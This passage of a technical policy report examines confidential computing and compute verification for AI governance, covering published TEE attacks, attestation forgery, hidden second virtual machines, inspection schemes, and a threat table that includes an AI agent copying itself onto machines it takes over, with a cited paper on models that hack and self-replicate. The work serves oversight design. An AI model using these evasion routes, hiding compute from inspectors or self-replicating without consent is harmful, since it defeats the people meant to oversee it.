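None of this helps against someone who downloads an openly available model, removes any safeguards and runs it in a rented TEE. There is no developer to alert, and the key server wouldn't stop them because the weights are public. The attestation would correctly show that the machine was running software without a filter.

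Counting chips wouldn't find this person either. A model with 70 billion weights fits easily on one server with eight H100s. Even if that server ran at peak speed for 90 days, it would perform only about 6% of the 10^24 operations allowed by the strictest proposed limit on training.

Someone with an unfiltered model could run it privately without a TEE. Cloud companies already avoid looking at their customers' code and data, and someone who didn't trust them could buy a server. A TEE adds protection against a curious employee or a court order for the contents of the machine's memory. Banning private inference would take that protection away from hospitals and law firms too, and the person with the unfiltered model could still use their own hardware.

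## How trusted hardware has been broken, and who gains

Private AI services depend on chips keeping secrets and producing true attestations, as would any rule that let companies prove what they had run. Researchers keep finding ways to defeat both protections. *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't, and How to Think About It*, a practitioner's overview from Unmitigated Risk, counts more than 50 published attacks on TEEs since 2017. Many of these attacks require an attacker who already controls the machine, such as a cloud company or an AI lab with its own data centre.

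### What the makers leave out

Chipmakers design confidential computing to keep out an operator who misuses software, but not one who opens the server and attacks the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, lists what a customer still has to trust, including AMD, its firmware, and the company that hosts the machine, which must not physically attack the chip or its connection to memory. Intel (2025) likewise acknowledges that its memory encryption gives only limited secrecy against someone with physical access and no protection against tampering by them.

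Chip makers also exclude many side channels from their security promises. In an attack called TDXRay, researchers reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a language model running in an Intel confidential virtual machine, without breaking the encryption, according to Unmitigated Risk. AMD's response, also titled *TDXRay*, classes the techniques as known, documented and outside what AMD promises to prevent. AMD leaves it to programmers to write software that leaks less. NVIDIA also excludes advanced physical and side-channel attacks, as *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* notes.

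The AMD primer argues that recent physical attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude such attacks from the threat model. That decision is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from Amazon and trusts Amazon to guard them. It doesn't help a regulator inspecting a lab that owns its data centre, because the lab itself could carry out the attacks AMD excludes. WhatsApp's users have the same problem with Meta, which controls the hardware they have to trust.

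### Three ways trust can fail

For the hospital that trains a model on patients' scans, the hardware could fail in any of these ways:

- Secrets leak out, and the operator reads the scans or the finished model.
- The hospital accepts a false attestation for a machine that has no protection.
- Someone misuses the maker's signing keys, which determine which chips count as genuine, and produces convincing reports for chips that don't exist.

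A false attestation can also lead to a leak, because the hospital would release its decryption keys to an open machine.

### From Foreshadow to TEE.fail

Two early attacks, Foreshadow (2018) and Plundervolt (2019), broke Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Foreshadow let other software on the same computer read protected memory, and Plundervolt caused calculation errors that revealed keys. Gloria Z cites both as evidence that attackers have many ways to break in, but also notes that such flaws could be patched.

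Three attacks in 2025 were harder to fix because they targeted the wiring between the processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then TEE.fail, which works on newer machines. Earlier work had put the equipment cost of such an attack at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried one out for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, and they think hobbyists could do the same.

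Two attacks published in 2026 need only software. One, from ETH Zurich, worked every time (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). In the other, Shen and Qin (2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*) extracted the root secret from which an AMD processor derives its attestation keys.

| Attack | Products | Access and equipment | What the researchers obtained | Maker's reply |
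|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, under €50 | Access to protected memory | Outside the stated protection; Intel says a mode on newer chips helps |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX on older servers | Physical, under $1,000 | A key for signing attestations | Outside the stated protection |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, plus control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; a program's signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine | Outside the stated protection |
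| Fabricked, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software and firmware | Access to protected memory, forged attestations | Firmware updates for three generations |
| Shen and Qin, 2026 | AMD's third-generation EPYC processors | Control of the host's software and firmware | The root secret, and with it forged attestations for any firmware version | No action needed, since AMD fixed the first flaw in 2021 |

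In the TEE.fail attack, Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from Intel machines that had Intel's highest trust rating, so a customer who checked for updates would have seen nothing wrong. Intel's statement on the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), maintains that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix.

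AMD's reply to Shen and Qin is less convincing. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) explains that the attack's first step is impossible on firmware released since 2021. But the operator decides which firmware its machines run. Once an operator has the root secret, it can forge a report that shows the latest firmware, so the customer can't tell from the report whether the machine is up to date. This matters a good deal for a regulator, who would have little other evidence.

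AMD sometimes releases updates for attacks it excludes. Shen reported another physical attack, which could let an attacker run programs on the small processor that produces AMD's attestations. AMD released updates for it anyway as an extra precaution, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026).

### What researchers have shown for NVIDIA's GPUs

With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues showed that a forged Intel report let them present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Their jobs then passed the checks for NVIDIA's confidential mode while running with no protection. The researchers don't report reading a GPU's protected memory or extracting an NVIDIA key. News coverage that Schneier (2025) quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* described TEE.fail as defeating the latest protections from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, which for NVIDIA goes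 further than the published results.

This is still serious, because the GPU's report proves only that a genuine chip is in confidential mode somewhere. The customer relies on the CPU's report to know that that chip is doing the work. If the CPU's report is false, a regulator could receive an attestation from an idle GPU while the job runs on another.

An operator who breaks the CPU's protection can also reach most of what the GPU protects. The confidential virtual machine, which the CPU protects, holds the hospital's scans, its program and the keys for its connection to the GPU before any data reaches the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that breaking into that virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too.

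Attacking the GPU directly looks harder because its memory is sealed inside the same package as the processor, while the devices used in 2025 fit where a server's memory plugs in. Gu and colleagues say opening the package is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. An attacker who opened an H100 without destroying it would find the memory unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell chips do encrypt this memory, but its researchers couldn't test one, and the claim doesn't fit NVIDIA's explanation of why encryption there is unnecessary.

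*PAGE404* (2026) broke the isolation between customers sharing one of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips. Its reviewers said that stronger attacks, such as recovering a language model's inputs or outputs, would have improved the paper. This attack matters little for large training runs, which don't share GPUs with other customers. None of the memory attacks in the table targeted NVIDIA's own CPUs, which its Vera Rubin racks use instead of Intel's or AMD's, so it isn't known how well those racks would resist them.

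### Reading a hidden job and forging a report

An operator with physical access might be able to read a job a tenant thinks is hidden. That weakens premise 2, the claim that encryption removes too much of what providers can observe. But the same operator might also be able to forge the attestations a regulator relies on, which weakens the best-known answer to premise 2.

Forging reports is easier to do on a large scale than reading jobs. To read a running job, the operator has to attack a machine the job is using, but it may need only one stolen key to forge reports. With a key from a single machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign false Intel reports on any computer.

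A regulator could make this harder by keeping a register of chips and expecting a different key from each. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, puts the time for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per server, attacking the 7,500 servers in a run of 10^26 operations would take one technician around 1,900 hours, or roughly a working year. A lab spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a secret run could easily afford that. The register would still help, because more people would have to know about the fraud and one of them might report it.

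Tenants without physical access gain much less from a broken TEE, and mostly lose privacy. The exception may be a company that rents a whole server without the provider's software on it. The Fabricked attack requires control of the host's software and firmware, so if the provider lets such a tenant change the firmware, the tenant might be able to deceive a regulator with a similar attack.

### Why cloud companies won't routinely break in

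The cost of equipment wouldn't stop a cloud company from spying on its tenants. At $1,000 each, kits for all 7,500 servers would cost $7.5 million, less than 2% of the $430 million rental price estimated earlier. The company would need far fewer kits if it checked only a sample of the servers.

The legal risk is much greater. A company that secretly read a customer's encrypted job would probably breach its contract and, in the hospital's case, privacy law. If the government required this, the constitutional objections to searching encrypted jobs could also apply.

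It would also be terrible for business, since companies pay for confidential computing to avoid this. The Ritual employee quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on the technology at Google before joining Apple, as saying "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". Glaze thinks confidential computing is meant to make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data, and doesn't expect it to stop every attack by the host.

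Even a company willing to take these risks would find the attacks awkward to carry out. KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM can leave no trace, but people would still have to get the equipment past the guards, install it and collect the results. TEE.fail's equipment monitors only one of a server's many memory channels, which is enough to steal a key but not to follow everything a training run does. Software attacks don't require physical access to the server, but they usually stop working when the maker releases a fix. It would be much simpler for a provider that objects to hidden jobs to stop offering confidential mode.

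So these attacks might help in a rare investigation of a particular suspect, perhaps with a court order, but they don't let a regulator monitor thousands of customers. A lab that wants to hide a forbidden run has far more reason to use them than an honest provider does. The flaws probably weaken attestation as a monitoring tool more than they weaken encryption as a way to avoid monitoring.

### Who holds the makers' keys

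A forger with help from a chip's maker wouldn't need to break the chip. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a hardware key can, in principle, produce valid attestations without having the chip. Customers therefore have to trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to protect those keys and refuse improper requests for them.

The Ritual employee thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for every processor they ship, but calls this speculative. The post suggests that the US government could demand the keys with a national security letter, a kind of secret order. It issued more than 11,000 of these in 2023. This seems doubtful, because the letters cover only limited kinds of customer records. But a government might have other legal powers, or a friendly relationship with the company.

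Trusting an American chip maker may be acceptable for an ordinary American rule, but probably not for a treaty, since China would have to accept attestations that an American company could forge. Gloria Z suggests spreading the trust across more keys. A regulator might accept a job only if chips from two makers in different countries had both signed the report, so that a forger would need both keys. Apple already does a version of this, requiring at least two independent vendors for some of its attestations. But Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so requiring signatures from two of them would protect better against a mistake or a thief than against the US government.

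Alternatively, each chip could derive its key from tiny random differences that arise during manufacturing, so the maker wouldn't have to generate the key or keep a copy. But somebody would still have to certify which keys belong to genuine chips, and a dishonest maker could certify a false key.

### Which flaws can be fixed

Makers can fix many software flaws with an update, and attestation can show that the update is installed. AMD released such an update after Google found in 2025 that attackers could load malicious low-level code into AMD processors, and it says a confidential virtual machine can check its attestation report for the fix. This check works only if nobody has stolen the key that signs the report.

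Stopping the 2025 memory attacks will require new hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to the way current server processors encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so patterns remain visible. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers, which changed the encryption with every write, resisted this kind of attack. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to the weaker method to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. They call for research into strong encryption that can cover that much memory. Intel has told them that an update can't change the encryption circuit, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

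In the meantime, a customer could ask for proof of where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that attestations don't show whether the building keeps physical attackers out, and proposes a way to prove that it does. Intel has published a similar mechanism, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. According to the Ritual employee's post, its software hadn't been released. Such a statement would reassure the hospital that its server is in a guarded Google building rather than somebody's basement. It wouldn't help a regulator who suspects Google, unless inspectors controlled access to the machines.

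Gloria Z puts the most hope in open chip designs, which outsiders can examine for mistakes and hidden weaknesses. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square are working on them, and some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. These projects make security components, which are far simpler than a whole AI chip. But if an open component held the keys and signed the reports, outsiders could check the part that matters most for attestation while NVIDIA kept the rest of its design secret. They would also need to confirm that the factory had built the published design, and Gloria Z acknowledges that manufacturing is still quite opaque.

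## Using trusted hardware to prove what was run

A cloud provider that can't read a confidential job can still refuse to host it until the customer proves certain facts about it. A regulator could require every provider to do this for large jobs. The customer would keep its code and data secret but would have to prove, for example, how many operations the job used, or that it had not trained on biological sequences.

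Suppose the hospital trains its image model under such a rule. The regulator approves a small program that starts the training, counts the steps and records the model's size. The hospital runs it inside its confidential virtual machine, and the processor's attestation shows that this program controlled the GPUs. When training ends, the regulator receives only the total number of operations and learns nothing about the scans. This count could be much more exact than an estimate from the cloud company's bill. For Marin's training run, the number of racks and the rental period gave an upper limit five times the planned amount of computing.

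### From a declaration to an inspection

The same idea can apply to a lab that owns its data centre. Gloria Z imagines one with 10,000 GPUs that declares it only runs inference with certain models. An inspector could check the declaration in five steps:

1. The lab records each job: the time, the server, the model, the input, the output and the computing it used.
2. It sends the inspector a hash of each record. The inspector can't read the record, but the lab can no longer alter it without changing the hash.
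3. The processor in each server signs an attestation of the software it started. The inspector checks that this is the approved software, which logs every job and applies any safety filters the rules require.
4. The inspector picks some of the hashes at random.
5. For those jobs, the lab loads the records and the model into a sealed computer on its own premises. This computer checks them against the hashes and runs the jobs again. The inspector learns only whether the results match.

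Shavit's scheme for training runs relied on the same combination of hashes and random samples. A small sample can be enough because the lab doesn't know which jobs the inspector will pick. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). If only 0.1% are false, the same chance takes a sample of about 3,000. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the data centre.

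The attestation in step 3 records only what the machine started, so someone who later took over its operating system could still swap a program or change a setting. Tinfoil, one of the private AI services, reduces this risk with a small program that runs first, enforces a configuration file covered by the hash, and collects the GPUs' own reports. The inspector would also need to be able to rebuild the program from its source code, as the auditors wanted for WhatsApp's service. Researchers have tried such protocols with a small model on a protected CPU, but Gloria Z notes that they still have to test them with frontier models.

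AI chips don't always give the same answer twice, which complicates step 5. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but round in the same way, so the order of addition can change the result. That order depends on the chip, the software, how the lab divides the model among chips, and how many requests the chips process together.

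Cankaya argues that only the last of these changes while a model is running. If a lab recorded one extra whole number for each step, an inspector could therefore reproduce the result exactly, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion weights, using software not yet optimized for speed.

### Accurate, compliant and complete

Gloria Z separates three things that an inspector would want to know about a lab's declarations.

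A lab can free 100 chips for other work by reporting that a job used 1,000 chips when it needed only 900. Re-running the job can expose this by showing how much computing it takes.

Records of computing jobs are compliant if the jobs follow the rules, for instance by using an approved model with its safety filters switched on. Attestation and re-running the jobs can both test compliance, at least for rules that a program can check.

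A lab's declarations are complete if they account for all the computing it did. The five steps can't show this, because the inspector draws the sample from the jobs the lab declared. A lab could answer every challenge honestly and still train a secret model on chips it never mentioned, or on known chips that it reports as doing other work.

### The second virtual machine

An attestation covers one virtual machine. The hypervisor on the same server can start a second one that runs a different model without logging, and the first can't detect it because confidential computing isolates them from each other.

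Gloria Z works out how much this could matter. If each of the 10,000 GPUs performs 10^15 operations per second, the data centre performs 10^19, and one per cent of that is 10^17. At this rate the lab would reach 10^24 operations, the limit in the strictest proposed treaty, in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to 100. If the chips ran at a more realistic 40% of peak speed, it would take 289 days.

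In a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, the hidden 1% would need more than 30 years to reach a limit of 10^26 operations, so the same trick would not work. But that is a small data centre by the standards of the leading labs. One per cent of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100 equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in about 170 days at 40% of peak speed. So the share of its computing that a lab can safely leave unexplained gets smaller as its fleet grows.

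To be sure that a lab of that size had not performed 10^24 secret operations in a year, an inspector would have to account for all but about 80 of its chips, or one in 21,000. The sampling would be manageable. If false or missing work were somewhere in the pool of records, about 64,000 clean checks, or fewer than 180 a day, would rule out a share that small with 95% confidence. However, the inspector does not have a pool of records that covers all of the lab's work.

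The gap is a little narrower on NVIDIA's GPUs than on CPUs. A GPU in confidential mode belongs to one virtual machine at a time, so the lab would have to give a second virtual machine separate GPUs or reset and reassign some. An inspector could make this harder by asking all 10,000 GPUs for fresh reports at unpredictable times. But a GPU's report doesn't show which job the GPU is running, so the inspector would still depend on the CPU's report, which researchers have shown how to forge.

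Researchers have proposed several ways to find or prevent the missing work:

| Method | What the inspector has to trust | Does it work on existing chips? | What existed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings signed by the chip | The chip and its maker's keys | Not yet | Unsigned readings only |
| Timed puzzles and memory tests | An accurate clock, and that no other hardware is answering | Yes | Laboratory tests on two GPU models |
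| Network taps with later re-runs | The inspector's own devices, simple optical parts and physical guards | Yes | Commercial taps, but no complete system |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Mathematics, and a complete list of jobs | Yes | Proofs for inference with 13 billion weights |
| Limits built into chips | The chip, its maker and whoever issues licences | Perhaps, through new firmware | Proposals |

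### Readings signed by the chip

A chip's total energy use covers all the work it did, whichever virtual machine the work ran on. If a lab declares that a GPU was idle for a week, but the GPU used as much energy as a busy one, the declaration is false. Energy readings are therefore direct evidence of whether a lab's declarations are complete, provided the inspector can trust the readings.

An inspector can't currently trust a chip's readings, because whoever controls the server can forge them. A signature added by the driver would only prove that the driver had sent the reading. The chip itself would have to sign the reading at the point of measurement.

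Each H100 already signs a report on its firmware and settings, so adding a total for energy or operations looks like a modest change. But NVIDIA would have to make that change, and anyone relying on the total would have to trust NVIDIA's signing keys.

### Puzzles with a deadline

The timed puzzles of Monfared and colleagues need no readings from the chip, because a busy chip answers late. The researchers built four versions, each of which puts a different part of the GPU under load:

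- In a hash puzzle, the GPU tries random inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a target. The time varies a lot because it depends on luck, so the inspector needs many answers.
- In a delay puzzle, it squares a large number over and over. Each step needs the result of the last, so the time is much more predictable.
- In a matrix puzzle, it multiplies square matrices with 32,768 rows.
- In a memory test, it stores a large block of random data and has to compute a hash from it whenever the inspector asks.

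The hash and delay puzzles ran on a T4, an older and much smaller GPU than the H100 used for the other two. All the puzzles took longer when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally slowed them more.

The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data. When they moved the data to the server's ordinary memory, the answer came more than 350 milliseconds later, an easily detectable delay. A language model with 72 billion weights needed so much memory that part of the data had to be moved out, and the delay revealed that the model was running. The test ran at random moments, up to two minutes apart, and used almost no extra power.

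Filling 60 of the 80 gigabytes on a typical H100 also leaves little room for legitimate work, so the test suits chips that a lab claims are idle or that run small models. For a chip supposed to be serving a large model, Gloria Z suggests requesting a quick computation on the model's own weights, which should be in memory anyway. A chip that had swapped in a different model would return the result late.

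The three computing puzzles have to run continuously, so they use power and slow down the lab's legitimate jobs. None of the four methods identifies the individual chip. Monfared and colleagues can tell one GPU model from another by its rounding errors, but they accept that one H100 could answer for another. This is fine for their purposes, but it is a weakness for an inspector worried about completeness, because a lab could keep a few spare chips to answer for the ones doing secret work. The inspector could make this expensive by challenging every chip at once, so that each spare could cover for only one other.

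Monfared and colleagues also set no threshold for a suspicious delay, and they report no rates of false alarms or missed cases. Their experiments show that hidden work causes a measurable delay on a single chip in a laboratory. An inspector monitoring 10,000 chips would need to know how often ordinary delays look the same.

A more drastic version of the memory test fills all the memory in a group of servers with random noise, which wipes whatever was there and proves that nothing else is left. Cankaya estimates this would take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a few hundred chips, and hours for their disks. The servers would have to stop their normal work first.

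### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

Cankaya, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that the United States and China will never trust the same chip. Researchers have shown how to sabotage a processor during manufacturing by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change adds no parts and leaves the layout the same, and an electron microscope can barely detect it. Arms-control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, but Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

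The design therefore leaves the lab's chips alone and watches the cables. It puts groups of servers inside a boundary that data can cross only on monitored links:

1. The inspector's tap, a simple device that nobody can reprogram, copies everything that crosses the link and sends out only hashes. It doesn't know whether it is looking at a user's question or a software update.
2. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, so the lab and the inspector receive the same signal. The lab calculates the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
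3. The lab keeps the original traffic and a list of which jobs it belongs to.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and sends the choice in through a one-way link.
5. The lab gives the matching traffic to at least three small groups of computers in a sealed room. The lab, the inspector and a third party each trust one of them.
6. Each group checks the hashes, runs the jobs again and looks for violations. The result leaves the room only if all of them agree.

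Each side needs to trust only its own computers. The few parts that both must inspect, such as fibre splitters, contain no computing circuits. A splitter is two strands of glass fused together, and an inspector can check it under a microscope.

The computers in the sealed room don't need trustworthy GPUs. Each party can pair an ordinary fast GPU with a small, simple device that holds the answer the lab claimed. The device sends the GPU only the inputs, then compares the GPU's result with the claimed answer. Because the GPU never receives the claimed answer, a sabotaged one can't copy it to fake a match.

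This comes closer to solving the completeness problem than attestation does, because the lab no longer decides what goes into the pool. Everything that crosses the boundary has a hash, and the lab has to explain any of it on demand. A lab that can't produce the matching traffic fails the check, whatever the reason.

The boundaries also make it harder to combine small amounts of hidden computing. For inference, Cankaya suggests groups of a few hundred chips. If a lab with 10,000 chips hides 1% of the computing in every group of 300, it gets the equivalent of three chips in each group. Three chips would need about 26 years to perform 10^24 operations, and they can't work with the hidden computing in other groups without sending traffic past a tap.

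A lab could instead devote one whole group to a secret run. At 40% of peak speed, 300 chips would perform 10^24 operations in about 96 days, and the results they exchanged would never cross the boundary. The tap would record training data going in, perhaps disguised as something else, and very little coming out. Cankaya proposes comparing what each group produced with what its chips could have produced. The lab would then need a good explanation for a group that answered few questions for three months, but nobody has published a detailed method for this comparison.

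A lab would also have to get the finished model out of the building. Cankaya thinks inspectors could use shielding, power-line filters and deliberate radio noise to keep any secret channel below a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, copying out a model with 70 billion weights would take about 35 years. But that rate is enough to send text faster than most people read, so the limit would not stop a lab from running the model inside the building and smuggling out the answers.

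Large declared training runs are harder to cover than inference because their chips exchange so much data. Inspectors would need either one boundary around the whole cluster or taps on its fastest internal links, and with taps they could probably record only random samples.

Most of the parts already exist. Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its stock exchange traffic, and telephone companies use taps for court-ordered surveillance. Cankaya wants the whole system to be ready within months and to cost less than a tenth, ideally less than a hundredth, of the price of the hardware it monitors. But nobody has built the complete system or seriously tried to defeat it. The devices that remove hidden messages from network traffic exist only as a research prototype on a reprogrammed switch, not in the fixed circuitry that a treaty would probably need. The whole system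 would also need protection by guards, cameras and inspections, so the design replaces trust in chip makers with a need for staff inside the building. Cankaya calls it a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed room. This mathematical method lets a lab prove to an inspector that a specific model produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the model or the data. Nobody has to trust a chip, because a false claim would fail the inspector's calculation.

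Proving a job took well over a thousand times as long as running it on zkLLM, a 2024 system. Cankaya's figures come from this system, which needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. Without the proof, the same work takes roughly 5 × 10^13 operations, which an A100 can do in less than a second. Newer systems may be faster.

With random sampling, this takes less computing than it might seem. Cankaya imagines a company with 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. If it set aside 100 GPUs for proofs, it could produce about 11,000 a day. If no proof failed that day, this would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the requests had broken the rules. If every request took the same amount of computing, those violations would use less than the capacity of 56 GPUs. Cankaya expects each proof for a model 100 times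 larger to need only ten times as much computing, but this extends a trend far beyond the models on which anyone has measured it.

Two technical problems remain. The proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the proofs' results differ slightly from what the lab's chips produced. The usual systems also reveal the model's design, though not its weights, and a lab might not accept revealing the design. These figures cover inference only.

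A zero-knowledge proof can show that a declared job happened as described, but it can't by itself show that the lab declared every job. A lab could prove a million honest jobs and leave out the one that matters. Cankaya's 0.028% holds only if the company's list contains every request, and in this design the network taps guarantee that.

### Limits built into chips

All of these methods are used to look for hidden work after the lab has done it. Offline licensing would instead limit how much computing a chip's owner could do without permission. Each chip would do a fixed amount of computing, then stop until it received a new licence signed by a regulator or the manufacturer. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 proposal by Petrie to do this in firmware to enforce export controls. Other researchers have suggested slowing chips down for particular kinds of work.

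Licences would help with completeness. The regulator would know how many operations it had licensed, and the chips could not have performed more, so it wouldn't have to read any of their work, encrypted or not. But a licence for one chip doesn't show whether it is working alone or with 30,000 others, so the regulator would still have to track who holds the licences.

A limit based on the kind of work would be harder to get right. Gloria Z considers a chip with one approved model permanently fixed into its circuits. Such a chip would be very secure, but labs change their models too often for anyone to want it.

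The scheme fails if enough unlicensed chips remain in use, and millions of chips already in data centres were not designed for it. New designs take years to reach customers. Whoever signs the licences could also switch off data centres in other countries, which would give many buyers a reason to buy elsewhere. A lab that got around the limit on one kind of chip, or stole the signing key, could run as much as it liked.

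### Laws on where chips are

As of December 2026, the American bill closest to passing concerns the simpler question of where a chip is. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

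Some ways of tracking a chip don't require a mechanism inside it. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections of the building, statements by the company, and signals from the chip itself. With signals, a server can work out the chip's maximum distance by timing its answer. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A smuggler could delay the answer but not speed it up. However, the chip has to sign the answer with its key, so anyone who had copied the key could reply from the permitted location instead.

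The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's staff had said privately, but never in writing, that they could meet them. If Foster's account is right, the industry's objection is more about cost or sales than engineering.

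Rehman, who has no legal training, noticed that the "periodic" inspections the bill gives as an option need not be a surprise, so a smuggler with enough warning could bring the chips back for the day.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Another measure in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

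Location checks help with the chips that an inspector doesn't know about, which are half of the completeness problem, but they don't show what a chip is running. They also can't enforce the November export rule, because a chip doesn't move when a Chinese company rents it. The bill covers chips that leave the United States, so it would not help anyone count the chips an American lab uses at home.

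### Putting the checks together

A 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues identifies six layers of verification for international agreements on AI, only one of which is monitoring built into the chips. The case for using several layers is that each can be fairly weak on its own.

Cankaya's explanation is that a cheating government that wants to stay in the treaty has to remain hidden every time, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can try again after every failure. In Gloria Z's example, the secret run takes at least 116 days. If all the checks together had only a 1% chance of exposing it on any one day, and the days were independent, the chance of exposure over 116 days would be 69%. That might be enough to deter a government that had a lot to lose.

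Combining several checks works only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Attestations, signed readings, location signals and licences all depend on keys inside the chip, so a government that obtained the maker's keys could defeat all four. A network tap, a power meter on the wall and an employee willing to talk to an inspector would be unaffected. A scheme with one check that depends on the chip's keys and one that doesn't is probably safer than a scheme with four that all depend on NVIDIA's keys.

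More checks also mean more false alarms. A hash mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. The agreement won't last long if the inspector treats every mismatch as a violation, but the checks won't deter cheating if the lab can blame every mismatch on a fault. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal, and agreeing then on how much more the lab must reveal each time a result remains unexplained.

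## Which actors could hide what

Hidden computing matters only if a dangerous actor can get enough of it, which is premise 5 of the argument. A fraud gang can do real damage with one rented chip, while a company training a frontier model needs tens of thousands. Actors also differ in whom they must hide from. A cloud customer has to hide from its provider, but a government with its own data centre has no provider.

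### Four questions about an opponent

A threat model describes the opponent that a defence has to withstand. Here, it depends mostly on how much compute the actor needs, whether it controls the hardware, who is monitoring it, and what it would lose if caught.

| Actor | Compute it needs | Does it control the hardware? | Who is watching? | What does it lose if seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal group using an open model | One or two chips | Only if it buys them | Usually nobody, until there is a victim | An account, and perhaps its members' freedom |
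| A company avoiding a reporting duty | About 32,000 chips for 90 days | No | Its cloud provider | A fine and its reputation |
| A developer and provider acting together | The same | Yes | A regulator, and their own staff | The same, plus the provider's other customers |
| A state with its own data centres | The same or more | Yes, and the guards and power supply too | Foreign intelligence services, and inspectors if a treaty admits them | The agreement, and its rivals' restraint |
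| An AI agent acting without consent | One or two chips per copy | Only if it takes over a machine | Its developer, and whoever owns the machine | The copies that someone finds |

(The figure of 32,000 chips is for a training run of 10^26 operations, on chips like the H100 at 40% of their peak speed.)

### A criminal group with a downloaded model

Criminals don't have to train a model, because they can download one. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of running two open models that could break into poorly protected servers. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two H100s, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs one A100, an older chip, at $1 to $2 an hour, and also fits on the best consumer graphics cards.

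Renting two H100s for 90 days would cost between $11,000 and $17,000. Even if the chips trained a model the whole time, they would perform about 6.2 × 10^21 operations, roughly a 160th of the strictest proposed limit. Two chips are also well below the proposed registration threshold of 16 H100s. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* notes that monitoring proposals generally leave out consumer hardware.

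Adapting a model for a crime can also be cheap. At six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning all 27 billion weights of the smaller model on 100 million tokens (around 75 million words) would take 1.6 × 10^19 operations, which is 60,000 times smaller than the strictest limit. That is about 11 hours of work for one H100, or $28 to $45 at the same prices, although the job would have to be spread over several chips to fit in memory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also warns that people can cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals.

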